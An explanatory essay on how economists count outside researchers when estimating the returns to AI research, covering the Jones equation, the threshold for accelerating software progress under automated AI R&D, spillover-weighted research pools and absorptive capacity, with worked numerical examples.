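# Counting outside researchers in AI progress estimates: spillover-weighted research stocks and absorptive capacity

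## Why it matters which researchers are counted

Economists of innovation try to estimate how much technical progress a given amount of research produces. For artificial intelligence (AI), the estimate bears on whether progress would speed up or gradually stop if AI systems took over AI research. Making the estimate requires a measure of progress over time and a research input series, which is a year-by-year measure of research effort, such as headcount, papers or deflated spending. Deciding whose effort to include in the series is difficult because ideas spread between organisations.

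Suppose a university group publishes a training method that lets a model reach the same performance with a fifth less computation. A frontier laboratory (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available) spends some months adapting the method and builds it into its next model. Counting only the laboratory's own staff as the source of this gain leaves out the people who had the idea. But if the university group is included, the analyst also has to decide how to count all the other outside researchers, meaning machine learning researchers who do not work for the laboratory, even those whose papers nobody there ever used.

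Agricultural economists faced the same problem decades ago. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, describes how early studies compared each American state's farm output with public spending on farm research, and how researchers later had to consider that research in Iowa might also have raised productivity in Nebraska.

### The Jones equation

Much of the work on AI progress borrows a formula that the growth economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy:

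dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI it usually stands for software efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A rose 700-fold. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises at a given moment, and R is the research input.

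The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, here the percentage change in the rate of progress caused by a one per cent change in the number of researchers working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, attribute the shortfall to "stepping on toes", in which, for example, two researchers independently hit on the same improvement in inkjet printing or several firms race for one patent.

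The exponent 1−β (beta) describes the net effect of past progress on present progress. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools and concepts, which Jones and Williams call standing on shoulders, but they also use up the easy ideas. If β is 0, a research staff of constant size increases A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds a constant amount to A each year, so the percentage growth rate falls as A grows.

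Evidence from older industries suggests that β is well above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) examined Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held for nearly half a century, but sustaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole, where growth held steady or slowed while research effort kept rising.

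### From the equation to r

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research and write as r, weighs the gain from adding researchers against the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A short derivation shows how to estimate it. Dividing both sides of the Jones equation by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

g_A = R^λ A^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns this into ln g_A = λ ln R − β ln A. Now suppose that A grows steadily, so that g_A stays the same from year to year. The left-hand side does not change over time, so the changes on the right must cancel: λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged,

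r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

An analyst therefore needs only the two growth rates. Both can conveniently be measured in log points per year, which are based on natural logarithms, so that 0.69 log points is one doubling. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is 6.55 log points in seven years, or about 0.94 a year. Moore's Law is growth of 0.35 log points a year, and research effort on chips grew at roughly 0.068, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5.

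Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r more intuitively, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Under steady growth, the two definitions give the same value because cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this shortcut the naive method and recommends it for rough estimates. The method can be accurate even without perfectly steady growth, for instance when research input keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small.

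### Why the value 1 is the dividing line

As long as humans do the research, r mostly tells a planner how fast the workforce must grow to keep progress steady. Its meaning changes when AI systems do the work, because the size of the research workforce then depends on the technology that the workforce is improving. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the step. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R equals some constant k times A. Putting kA in place of R in the Jones equation gives a growth rate of

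g_A = k^λ A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1 (λ is larger than β), each improvement in software raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Forethought illustrates the difference with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double software efficiency, so that the same hardware can then run two such researchers. In one version, each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18). The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and r is about 0.63. In the other version, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but only in the first does the difficulty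 grow faster than the workforce.

The derivation of the threshold sets aside computation and data, each of which Chan and colleagues treat as a possible bottleneck. They also note that r must eventually drop below 1, since physical limits cap how efficient software can become. Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. In Forethought's example, with r at 0.7 and a first doubling time of one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

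Substituting kA for R also assumes that AI systems replace everyone who contributed to R, though this assumption is less often noted. If half of the useful ideas used to come from universities, and automation reaches only the laboratory, then part of R does not scale with A. The choice of whom to count therefore affects both the estimate of r and what that estimate implies.

### Growth counts, size does not

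Suppose software efficiency grows at 1.1 log points a year, or threefold. This illustrative figure falls between the 0.94 implied by the GPT-2 comparison and the 1.85 implied by the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use. If the research input grows at 0.85 log points a year, more than doubling annually, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. If it grows at 0.20, about 22 per cent a year, r is 1.1/0.20, or 5.5.

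The two calculations assume the same technology and differ only in how many researchers they count. With λ set to 1 and R tied to A as above, each doubling of software takes about 85 per cent as long as the one before if r is 1.29, but about 57 per cent as long if r is 5.5. A modest downward revision of software progress, from 1.1 to anything under 0.85, would push the lower r below 1. Published central estimates of r for AI are also not far above 1, so the choice of which researchers to count deserves close attention.

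The size of the workforce, by contrast, does not affect r. Multiplying R by a hundred in every year adds the same constant to ln R each year, so the growth rate of R stays the same. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some form of AI software research. If both groups had grown at the same rate, counting one instead of the other would not change r.

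Narrow and broad counts of researchers are unlikely to have grown at the same rate. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field a narrow count can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. A team that goes from 10 people to 100 has grown tenfold, while the same 90 recruits enlarge a field of 10,000 by less than one per cent. A narrow count of a young, fast-hiring organisation therefore tends to produce a low estimate of r, the returns to research effort, and a broad count tends to produce a high one.

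When an analyst adds insiders and outsiders into a single total, the total's growth rate is the average of the two groups' growth rates, weighted by each group's share. The groups' relative sizes therefore matter a good deal, although their overall size still does not. If the analyst counts every outsider in full, combining a small, fast-growing laboratory with a large, slow-growing field gives a total that grows at close to the field's rate.

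### Three populations to choose from

The narrowest population to count is the staff of one laboratory. This suits a measure of that laboratory's own software efficiency, and it would be the right choice if the laboratory invented everything it used. But hiring sprees affect this count the most, and they raise g_R whether or not the new staff produce much progress.

A wider count includes researchers at all frontier laboratories. They work on similar problems with similar amounts of computation, so a method that works in one laboratory has a fair chance of working in another. But laboratories that keep their work secret may each solve the same problem separately. A combined count includes this duplicated labour, which the equation can represent only as a lower λ. Since λ means something different for each population, an r estimated from one laboratory's headcount is not interchangeable with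 an r estimated from the whole industry's.

The broadest option is to count everyone who publishes in machine learning, whether at a company or a university. This includes the university group in the opening example, but also many people whose work has little to do with frontier models. Forethought judges that the vast majority of the world's AI software researchers are not working on improving state-of-the-art capabilities. The field also has no agreed boundary. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates may use the number of distinct authors who have published in a domain, which means deciding whether a paper on computer vision belongs in a count meant for language models.

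The researchers counted have to match the measure of progress. If A tracks the best software efficiency achieved anywhere, many organisations contributed to it, so dividing its growth by the growth of one company's staff leaves out the other organisations' research effort.

### Borrowed ideas, purchased goods and lost customers

The case for counting outside researchers rests on knowledge spillovers. Griliches defines a true spillover as research teams in one industry borrowing ideas from the research results of another, and the definition extends readily to laboratories. The borrowed idea is nonrival, meaning that one laboratory's use of it leaves no less for others. The university group's work can therefore count in full toward the research input of every laboratory that uses it, whereas an employee's working day goes to one employer.

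Griliches distinguishes knowledge spillovers from another benefit that often goes by the same name. For years the computer industry sold better machines at prices that did not reflect the improvement, so the industries that bought them looked more productive. Those industries had bought the results of other people's research at a discount, but had not necessarily learned anything from it. Purchases are also a poor guide to how ideas spread between industries. Makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments may buy little from each other but still benefit from each other's research, because they work on similar things.

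The distinction matters for AI because laboratories buy so much hardware. A faster chip lets a laboratory do more computation, but it does not by itself reduce the computation needed to reach a given performance, so A is unchanged. The sale of the chip is therefore no reason to include its designers in R. If the chip company also publishes a method for training with less precise arithmetic, and a laboratory's researchers adopt it, that is a spillover, and there is a case for counting the people who developed the method. New chips also contribute to research by making more experiments possible, but that contribution belongs under computation.

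Copying by rivals also needs separate treatment. In the model of Jones and Williams, a new product can replace an old one and take over its profits. They call this business stealing and distinguish it from the knowledge that passes to later researchers. A company that reproduces a leading laboratory's model may take customers from the laboratory without teaching it anything. The copier gains knowledge and becomes more efficient, but the frontier does not move. Revenue or market value would mix the lost sales with the shared knowledge, which is one reason to measure research output as software efficiency.

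### Two ways to get the count wrong

If an analyst leaves out people whose ideas the laboratories used, and their numbers grew more slowly than the laboratories' staff, the measured input grows too fast and r comes out too low. If an analyst counts people whose work never reached a frontier model, and their numbers grew slowly, measured R grows too slowly and r comes out too high. If their numbers instead grew rapidly during a boom, r comes out too low. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that a wrongly drawn boundary distorts r unless the numbers of people on either side of it grew at the same rate.

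For some purposes, it hardly matters which researchers are counted. Bloom and colleagues measured only American research effort, which rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth stayed flat or declined. They acknowledged that research done abroad could be included, but reasonably judged that this would not change their conclusion that ideas had become harder to find. The choice matters more for the AI estimate, because its interpretation depends on whether it is above or below 1.

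Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but dropped the case. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they did not know how to construct a series that captured all the relevant research. Erdil and colleagues think the data are usually too limited to choose among candidate series by how well each explains the record of progress, because in many practical cases no series for research input does significantly better than setting λ to zero, which amounts to assuming that research effort has no effect.

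## How economists build a pool of outside research

Innovation economists usually count outsiders' research only in part. They keep an organisation's own research in one series and everyone else's in another. In the second series, they multiply each outsider's research by a spillover weight, a fraction that reflects how much the organisation might learn from it. The weighted sum is the organisation's external research pool.

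### An inside stock and an outside pool

Griliches (1998), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, a reprint of an article from 1979, set out the framework that much later work follows. It treats knowledge as an input to production alongside labour and machinery. Each firm has a research stock, which is its accumulated past research effort with older effort discounted for obsolescence. In the simplest version, the output of firm i is

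Y_i = B X_i^(1−γ) K_i^γ K_a^μ

X_i is an index of the firm's labour and capital, K_i is its own research stock, K_a is the sum of all research stocks in its industry, and B is a constant. The exponents γ (gamma) and μ (mu) are elasticities. If γ is 0.10 and μ is 0.05, a small firm that adds one per cent to its own stock gains about 0.10 per cent in output. When the industry's total rises by one per cent, every firm in the industry gains 0.05 per cent, including those that did none of the extra research.

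Industry-level figures combine the two effects. Griliches showed that if all the firms face the same prices, and so use research and other inputs in the same proportion, industry output depends on K_a with an exponent of γ + μ, or 0.15 here. A study of single firms and a study of their industry can therefore report different elasticities and both be right. In AI, the returns to one laboratory's effort, with everyone else's held fixed, should differ in the same way from the returns to the whole field's effort.

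A plain sum makes every firm's research equally useful to every other firm. Griliches thought this made little sense across a range of industries, and replaced it with a weighted sum:

S_i = Σ_j w_ij K_j

S_i is the external research pool of organisation i, and the sum runs over all other organisations j. Griliches describes the weight w_ij as the "effective fraction" of j's knowledge that i borrows, and expects it to shrink as the technological distance between i and j grows.

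The weights have to come from information other than the productivity data, such as how close industries are to each other. Griliches ruled out the alternative, which is to enter each outside industry's research as a separate variable and estimate its effect, because there were too few observations. About 20 years of data on each of about 20 industries is not enough to estimate 20 separate effects in every industry's equation. Frontier laboratories have an even shorter record, so the problem is worse for them.

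### Turning yearly effort into a stock

To get from yearly research to a stock, economists use the perpetual inventory formula, which they also apply to buildings and machines:

K_t = (1−δ)K_(t−1) + R_t

Each year the stock loses a fraction δ (delta), the depreciation rate, and gains that year's research R_t. If an organisation puts in 100 researcher-years annually and δ is 15 per cent, its stock settles at about 667, where the yearly loss equals the 100 coming in. If it then doubles its effort to 200, the next year's stock is 0.85 × 667 + 200, or about 767, a rise of only 15 per cent. A stock therefore smooths out hiring booms, which matters for young laboratories.

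The right depreciation rate, δ, depends on whether the analyst is measuring private or social losses. A firm's knowledge loses value to the firm when rivals learn it, but Griliches points out that society loses nothing, since the knowledge still exists and more people have it. Society loses only when new knowledge makes old knowledge redundant. Griliches therefore expected the social rate to be lower than the private one, and lower still for research by universities and public agencies. The social rate is the relevant one for an external pool, because the pool contains knowledge that has already leaked or is about to.

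Evidence on the depreciation rate is poor. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, applied two methods to American manufacturing firms between 1974 and 2003. Production functions, which relate firms' output to their inputs, implied depreciation near zero or even appreciation. The firms' market values implied depreciation of 20 to 40 per cent a year, depending on the period. In a separate presentation, Hall gives 15 per cent as the conventional rate and notes that choosing the wrong rate causes only a small bias in studies that use growth rates.

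The reason is that when research effort grows at a steady annual rate g, the formula gives

K_t = R_t (1+g)/(g+δ)

The fraction on the right does not change from year to year, so the stock grows exactly as fast as the effort, whatever δ is. Since r, the returns to research, depends on growth rates, the choice of δ does not affect it for a single organisation. It does for a pool, because δ also affects how much each member contributes. With δ at 15 per cent, an organisation that doubles its effort every year holds a stock worth 1.7 years of its current effort, while one whose effort grows by 10 per cent a year holds 4.4 years' worth. With δ at 40 per cent, the figures are 1.4 and 2.2. A low δ gives more weight to old, slow-growing organisations and so lowers the growth rate of the pool.

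Lags raise a similar difficulty. A project may take more than a year, the firm then has to decide to use the result, and adoption is gradual. Griliches reasoned that commercial research has its largest effect on the firm's productivity three to five years later, and that little of the private benefit remains after ten. But the perpetual inventory formula gives the newest research the largest weight. Analysts can correct for this by replacing R_t with research from an earlier year, such as R_(t−2). The lag is probably shorter for AI, and it may well be longer for outsiders' research, which someone at the laboratory first has to notice, than for insiders' research, which colleagues can start using the same week.

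A research stock also doesn't fit the Jones equation, in which R is current effort and past research already has its effect through A, the level of software efficiency. Putting a stock in place of R would count past research twice, so the stock belongs in an equation for the level of A. The two approaches agree when λ is 1 and δ is zero, because adding up the Jones equation over time then makes A proportional, in the long run, to cumulative research raised to the power r, which matches Forethought's definition of r. A positive δ in the equation for the level of A implies that software efficiency would fall if research stopped, which is hard to believe, since a laboratory that dismissed its researchers would still have its algorithms. An analyst who keeps the Jones equation can apply the spillover weights to outsiders' current effort instead of their stocks.

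### Weighting by similarity

The official classification of industries provides a rough measure of how closely related firms are. Griliches supposed that a firm learns most from others in the same narrow industry, less from the broader group around it, and still less from the rest of its sector. The classification does not rank closeness beyond the sector, so it does not show whether leather is closer to food or to textiles.

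In 1986 the economist Adam Jaffe found a way to place every firm on one map. Patent offices file each patent under a technology class, so a firm's patents reveal the mix of fields in which it works. Jaffe compared the mixes of two firms. The result is a measure of technological proximity, meaning how similar two organisations' research fields are. If T_ik is the share of firm i's patents in class k, then

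w_ij = Σ_k T_ik T_jk / (√(Σ_k T_ik²) × √(Σ_k T_jk²))

The numerator is large when both firms concentrate on the same classes, and the denominator adjusts for how concentrated each firm is. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for each firm. It equals 0 for firms with no class in common and 1 for firms with identical proportions, even if one firm is a hundred times larger.

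Consider an invented laboratory that divides its research between language modelling, vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Outside it are group U, with proportions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and a research stock of 2,000, and group V, with proportions 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and a stock of 5,000. For the laboratory and U, the top of the fraction is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.47 and the bottom is 0.735 × 0.678 = 0.498, so the weight is about 0.94. For the laboratory and V, the same steps give 0.24/0.597, or about 0.40. The laboratory's external pool is

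0.94 × 2,000 + 0.40 × 5,000 ≈ 3,900

against 7,000 without weights. Group V still supplies slightly more than half of the pool, because its size makes up for its distance.

Real weights are usually much smaller. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, applied Jaffe's measure to American companies, using 426 patent classes. According to the paper's supplement, the average proximity between two firms was only 0.038, although IBM scored 0.76 with the chip maker Intel, 0.64 with Apple and 0.46 with Motorola. They made the same calculation with sales by industry to measure which firms competed for customers. On that measure IBM scored 0.65 with Apple but 0.01 with Intel, so companies can do similar research without selling in the same markets. Conversely, Gillette and Valence Technologies both sold batteries, but their research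 had almost nothing in common.

The weights in the invented example differ from 0.038 partly because the example uses fewer classes. With three broad fields, almost everyone in machine learning looks fairly close to everyone else, while with 426 narrow ones, most pairs share little. AI research has no official list of fields, so the analyst's choice of categories would affect the size of the pool.

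The formula also leaves out openness. A competitor with the same mix of fields as group U would also get a weight of 0.94, even if it kept all its methods secret while U published everything. The weight is also symmetric. The laboratory counts 94 per cent of U's stock towards its pool, and U would count 94 per cent of the laboratory's, even though knowledge may flow mostly one way between a university group and a secretive company. The cosine measures only the opportunity to learn, so U's weight would stay at 0.94 even if the group spent years on tricks that work in small language models and fail in large ones.

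Secrecy can also distort the laboratory's own position on the map. IBM made chips for its own computers but did not sell them, so its closeness to Intel was only 0.01 in the sales data, compared with 0.07 in a database that tracked its chip-making subsidiaries. An AI laboratory that withholds its work on language models but publishes the rest would be misplaced in the same way. If its papers showed proportions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its weights would become 0.78 for U and 0.80 for V. The pool would rise from 3,900 to about 5,600 with no change in anybody's research.

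### Crediting links between fields

The cosine measure does not count overlap between different classes. A vision group and a language group with no field in common would score zero, even if one group's training methods were useful to the other. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen proposed a variant, the Mahalanobis measure, to account for such overlap. In the 2010 version of their paper, they reason that firms tend to bring together the technologies that benefit most from each other, so the combinations found inside firms suggest which fields are related.

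The calculation adds one step to Jaffe's. For every pair of patent classes k and l, the analyst computes a link Ω_kl (omega), which is the cosine between the two classes' distributions across firms. It is 1 for a class paired with itself, near 1 for classes that usually occur in the same firms, and 0 for classes that never do. The weight between two organisations then takes in every pair of classes:

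w_ij = Σ_k Σ_l T_ik Ω_kl T_jl / (√(Σ_k T_ik²) × √(Σ_k T_jk²))

If all the links between different classes are zero, this reduces to Jaffe's measure. Suppose instead that language modelling and vision have a link of 0.5 and the other pairs have none. The laboratory's language work now counts as partly related to V's vision work, so the laboratory's weight on V rises from 0.40 to 0.89. Its weight on U rises from 0.94 to 1.13, and the pool grows to about 6,700. A weight above 1 cannot be a fraction of U's knowledge, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to one another.

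The measure suits AI in one respect, since methods from one field of AI are often used in others. But large technology companies and universities work in nearly every field, for money and prestige as well as learning. If most organisations work in most fields, most links will be strong, and the measure will do little to separate relevant research from the rest.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen also describe an ideal spillover measure and compare the candidates with it. A good measure should allow for spillovers between fields and change little when an analyst redraws field boundaries. Their supplement shows why Jaffe's division by the bottom term helps. Merging language modelling and reinforcement learning into one field raises the top term for the laboratory and U from 0.47 to 0.74, or 57 per cent. The bottom term rises too, so the cosine only moves from 0.94 to 0.99. A measure that used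 the top term alone would make organisations look much closer just because the analyst had used coarser categories.

They also want a measure to rest on a model of how firms come to share fields, so they borrow from the economics of location. Factories cluster partly to learn from their neighbours and partly because the site has natural advantages, such as a port. Firms may choose research fields for similar reasons. Two AI companies might both work on language models because customers pay for them, and then the overlap in their research is weak evidence that either learns from the other.

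### Weighting by citations

Citations are more direct evidence of use, and Griliches had already suggested using patent cross-references to measure distance. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million American patents to build a full map of citations between fields. Each citation represents knowledge moving from the cited field to the citing one. Citations in each direction are counted separately, so the weights between two fields can differ by direction. Patents on computer peripherals, for example, drew more on computer communications than communications patents drew on peripherals.

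Raw counts mostly reflect how many patents each field produces and how freely it cites, so the analyst has to divide them by something. Acemoglu and colleagues used two denominators for different purposes. To describe the network, they divided by the citing field's total citations to other fields:

m_(j→k) = citations from j to k / all citations from j to other fields

The weights for each citing field then sum to one and show where its borrowed ideas come from. Patents on nuclear technology and X-rays, for instance, took about 25 per cent of their outside inputs from electrical measuring and testing. To predict later patenting, they divided instead by the number of patents in the cited field, separately for each year of age a from one to ten:

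CiteFlow_(j→k,a) = citations from j to k at age a / patents in k

This gives the rate at which field *j* uses a typical patent from field *k*, *a* years after the invention. To predict patenting in *j*, economists multiply this rate by the number of patents *k* produced *a* years ago, then add up the results over all fields and ages. The rates from 1975 to 1994 predicted differences in patenting after 1995 well.

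The age breakdown matters because ideas take longer to reach distant fields. One year after an invention, 62 per cent of the citations to it came from its own narrow patent class, compared with 51 per cent after ten years. A single lag for all outsiders would therefore count distant research too early. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that fields drew mainly on about ten upstream classes, which is evidence against both counting all outsiders equally and counting none.

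For building a pool, it is better to divide the laboratory's citations to each group by that group's output than by the laboratory's total outside citations. Suppose groups U and V have stocks of 2,000 and 5,000 papers, and the laboratory's own papers cite U 600 times and V 400 times. Dividing by the laboratory's 1,000 outside citations gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying these weights by the stocks counts V's size twice, since V attracts many citations partly because it has written many papers. V then makes up 63 per cent of the pool, although it received 40 per cent of the citations. Dividing by each group's papers gives weights of 600/2,000 = 0.30 and 400/5,000 = 0.08, and V then makes up exactly 40 per cent of the pool.

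| Weighting method | Weight on U | Weight on V | Pool | V's share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 7,000 | 71% |
| Cosine | 0.94 | 0.40 | 3,900 | 52% |
| Mahalanobis, with a language–vision link of 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 6,700 | 66% |
| Citations divided by the laboratory's total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3,200 | 63% |
| Citations divided by the cited group's papers | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1,000 | 40% |

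The last column matters more for r than the one before it, because the groups' shares determine how fast the pool grows. If U grew by 10 per cent and V did not grow, the pool would grow by 2.9 per cent without weighting and by 6 per cent with the per-paper citation weights.

People cite work for many reasons besides having built on it. Patent examiners add some citations, and applicants include others to meet legal duties. Machine learning researchers cite competing methods they have outperformed and surveys they have only skimmed. Citations also miss some borrowing. A laboratory that uses a published method in an unpublished model leaves no citation, and neither does a new employee who brings a technique from a previous job. If a laboratory publishes mostly the research it considers commercially harmless, its citations will show the sources of that research, which may differ from the sources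 of its best models.

### Weights that go out of date

Most studies keep the weights fixed over a long period. In the 2007 version of their paper, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen computed each firm's mix of fields from its average patent shares between 1970 and 1999 and used it for a panel running from 1981 to 2001. Fixed weights are defensible where fields change slowly. In the patent network of Acemoglu and colleagues, the weights from one decade had a correlation above 0.9 with those from the next, and above 0.8 after 20 years. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen still recalculated the firms' positions when they extended the company data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018).

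AI researchers can change subject much faster than patent classes do. Suppose group V moves half of its vision work to language modelling, so that its proportions become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its weight rises from 0.40 to 0.92. Fixed weights would miss this change. But applying the new weight to V's whole stock would overstate the pool, raising it from 3,900 to about 6,500, because V's old vision papers would be counted as if they were about language.

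A better procedure is to weight each year's research before accumulating it:

S_(i,t) = (1−δ)S_(i,t−1) + Σ_j w_(ij,t) R_(j,t)

V's old research then keeps its old weight, and only its new research gets the new one. The pool grows faster than V's headcount for a few years, which is reasonable because more of V's effort has become relevant to the laboratory. However, the analyst needs separate weights for each year, and yearly weights based on small numbers of papers or patents will be erratic.

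### The scale of the weights

These methods all determine how much one outsider counts relative to another, but not how much outsiders count relative to insiders. The pools in the table run from 1,000 to 7,000 for the same two groups, and nothing in how the weights are constructed favours one total over another. A cosine of 0.40 means that two mixes of fields are moderately similar, not that the laboratory absorbs 40 per cent of what the other group knows.

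In Griliches's equation this does no harm. The pool enters as a separate factor with its own exponent μ, so multiplying every weight by ten changes the constant B and nothing else. The scale becomes important when the analyst wants a single research input, as in the Jones equation, and adds the pool to the laboratory's own stock:

total input = K_i + θS_i

θ (theta) is the value of one unit of the pool in units of inside research. Suppose the laboratory's own stock is 1,000 and its pool, by the cosine method, is 3,900. With θ at 1, outsiders make up 80 per cent of the total. With θ at 0.1, they make up 28 per cent. Published weights are silent on which is right, so θ has to come from outcomes.

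Anyone who can estimate the exponents γ and μ can calculate θ, the value of an extra unit of the pool relative to an extra unit of own research. An extra unit of own research raises output by γY/K, and an extra unit of the pool raises it by μY/S, so at the margin θ = (μ/γ)(K/S). With γ at 0.10 and μ at 0.05, as before, θ is 0.5 × 1,000/3,900, or about 0.13. For the per-paper citation pool of 1,000, θ is 0.5. In both cases θS is 500, so the outside pool is worth half as much as the laboratory's own stock. The pool's arbitrary scale would cancel out of θS if the exponents were the same for both pools.

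Estimating μ is the hard part. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen warn that organisations in the same field share opportunities as well as knowledge. When a promising line of research opens up, they all invest more and improve, which may look in a regression like learning from one another. They also note that random undercounting of the pool would bias the estimated spillover towards zero. Their sample of listed companies covered about 62 per cent of American industrial research spending in 1995. An AI pool would have gaps too, but probably not random ones, since the most secretive organisations are often among the most relevant.

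The 2007 version of the study covered 715 firms over two decades. Frontier laboratories are few and mostly young, and they disclose little about their research effort or software efficiency. For now, anyone who wants a value of θ for them has to borrow the ratio of μ to γ from other industries or try a range of values.

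## Why outside ideas need inside researchers

If θ, the value of a unit of outside research relative to a unit of inside research, is fixed, then a laboratory gains as much from a published method when it has ten researchers as when it has a thousand. That is implausible, because somebody at the laboratory has to find the paper, understand it and make the method work in a different system. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, give the example of the jet engine plans that Britain gave the United States during the Second World War. Redrawing the plans to suit American practice took ten months, even though their owners wanted to share them.

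An organisation's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise, assimilate and use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to build this ability. On their account, research spending produces new inventions and also helps firms learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories.

### The 1989 model

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, the knowledge that firm i gains in a given period is

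z_i = M_i + γ_i(σ Σ_j M_j + T)

M_i is the firm's own research, and the sum adds up the research M_j of all its rivals. σ (sigma) is the fraction of rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 if they keep everything secret to 1 if they keep nothing secret. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. γ_i is the firm's absorptive capacity, meaning the fraction of the available outside knowledge that it can use. It also runs from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with the exponent γ in Griliches's equation. (Cohen and Levinthal write θ where σ stands here.)

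The important assumption concerns γ_i, which rises with the firm's own research, but by less and less as that research grows. The original model does not fix the exact shape of the curve. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, uses a convenient one:

γ_i = 1 − e^(−M_i/d)

Here d is the difficulty of learning, in the same units as M_i. A firm whose own research equals d can use 63 per cent of the outside knowledge available to it. The table applies the formula to an invented firm that has 1,000 units of outside knowledge available and grows from 100 researchers to 110.

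| Difficulty (d) | γ with 100 researchers | γ with 110 researchers | Extra outside knowledge used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 3 |
| 80 | 0.713 | 0.747 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 9 |

A firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to learn. When learning is easy, the firm already uses nearly all of it, so the recruits add little beyond their own discoveries. At a difficulty of 80, they let the firm use another 34 units, more than three times the 10 units of research they do themselves.

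The last row is an exception that Cohen and Levinthal's assumptions rule out. They let the effect of own research on γ increase without limit as difficulty rises. In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) object that this cannot hold when outside knowledge is almost impossible to absorb. In their more general model, greater difficulty first raises the value of own research and later lowers it. With Dreyfus's formula, the turning point is where d equals M_i.

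Cohen and Levinthal expect learning to be harder when knowledge is complex, when it is not written down, when the outside source did not have the firm's needs in mind, and when each finding builds on earlier ones. Following a fast-moving field also takes a larger staff. Machine learning is probably easy to learn from in one of these ways, since much of it is available as papers and code, but hard in several others.

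### Weights that belong to a pair

In the equation, each unit of a rival's research counts γ_i × σ towards the firm's knowledge, and each unit of university knowledge counts γ_i. The weight on outside research therefore depends on the firm that receives it. If openness and difficulty also vary between sources, a natural extension is

w_ij = σ_j × γ(M_i, d_ij)

where σ_j is the openness of source j, and d_ij is how hard organisation i finds j's work. This weight, unlike the cosine measure of technological proximity, can differ by direction. A small university group, for instance, may lack the staff to reproduce a large laboratory's experiments even when the laboratory publishes them. The cosine could still help to estimate d_ij, since similar research is usually easier to follow.

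The weight also rises as the receiving firm grows. If the firm in the example doubles from 100 to 200 researchers, with d at 80, γ rises from 0.71 to 0.92. The firm now uses 918 units of outside knowledge instead of 714, even though outsiders have done no more research.

This complicates the rule that counting a slow-growing field lowers the growth rate of the research input. Let S be everything within reach, σ Σ_j M_j + T. For a small laboratory facing difficult material, γ is close to M/d, so total input is roughly M(1 + S/d). That total grows as fast as the laboratory's staff if S is constant, and faster if S is growing. Counting outsiders then leaves the estimate of r, the returns to research, unchanged or lowers it. For a laboratory so large that γ is close to 1, total input is about M + S, and counting a slow-growing field raises the estimate of r as usual.

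Absorption also affects how well a regression can estimate θ. With 100 researchers, a difficulty of 80 and 1,000 units within reach, one more researcher adds 4.6 units of knowledge, 1 from new research and 3.6 from better absorption. One more unit of outside knowledge adds 0.71, or about 0.16 times as much. Leahy and Neary prove more generally that costly absorption raises the return to own research and lowers the relative return to rivals' research. An analyst who used 0.16 as θ would credit insiders with the outside knowledge they help absorb, and would conclude that outsiders supplied about 61 per cent of the total input (156 units out of 256). In the model, outside knowledge makes up 88 per cent (714 units out of 814).

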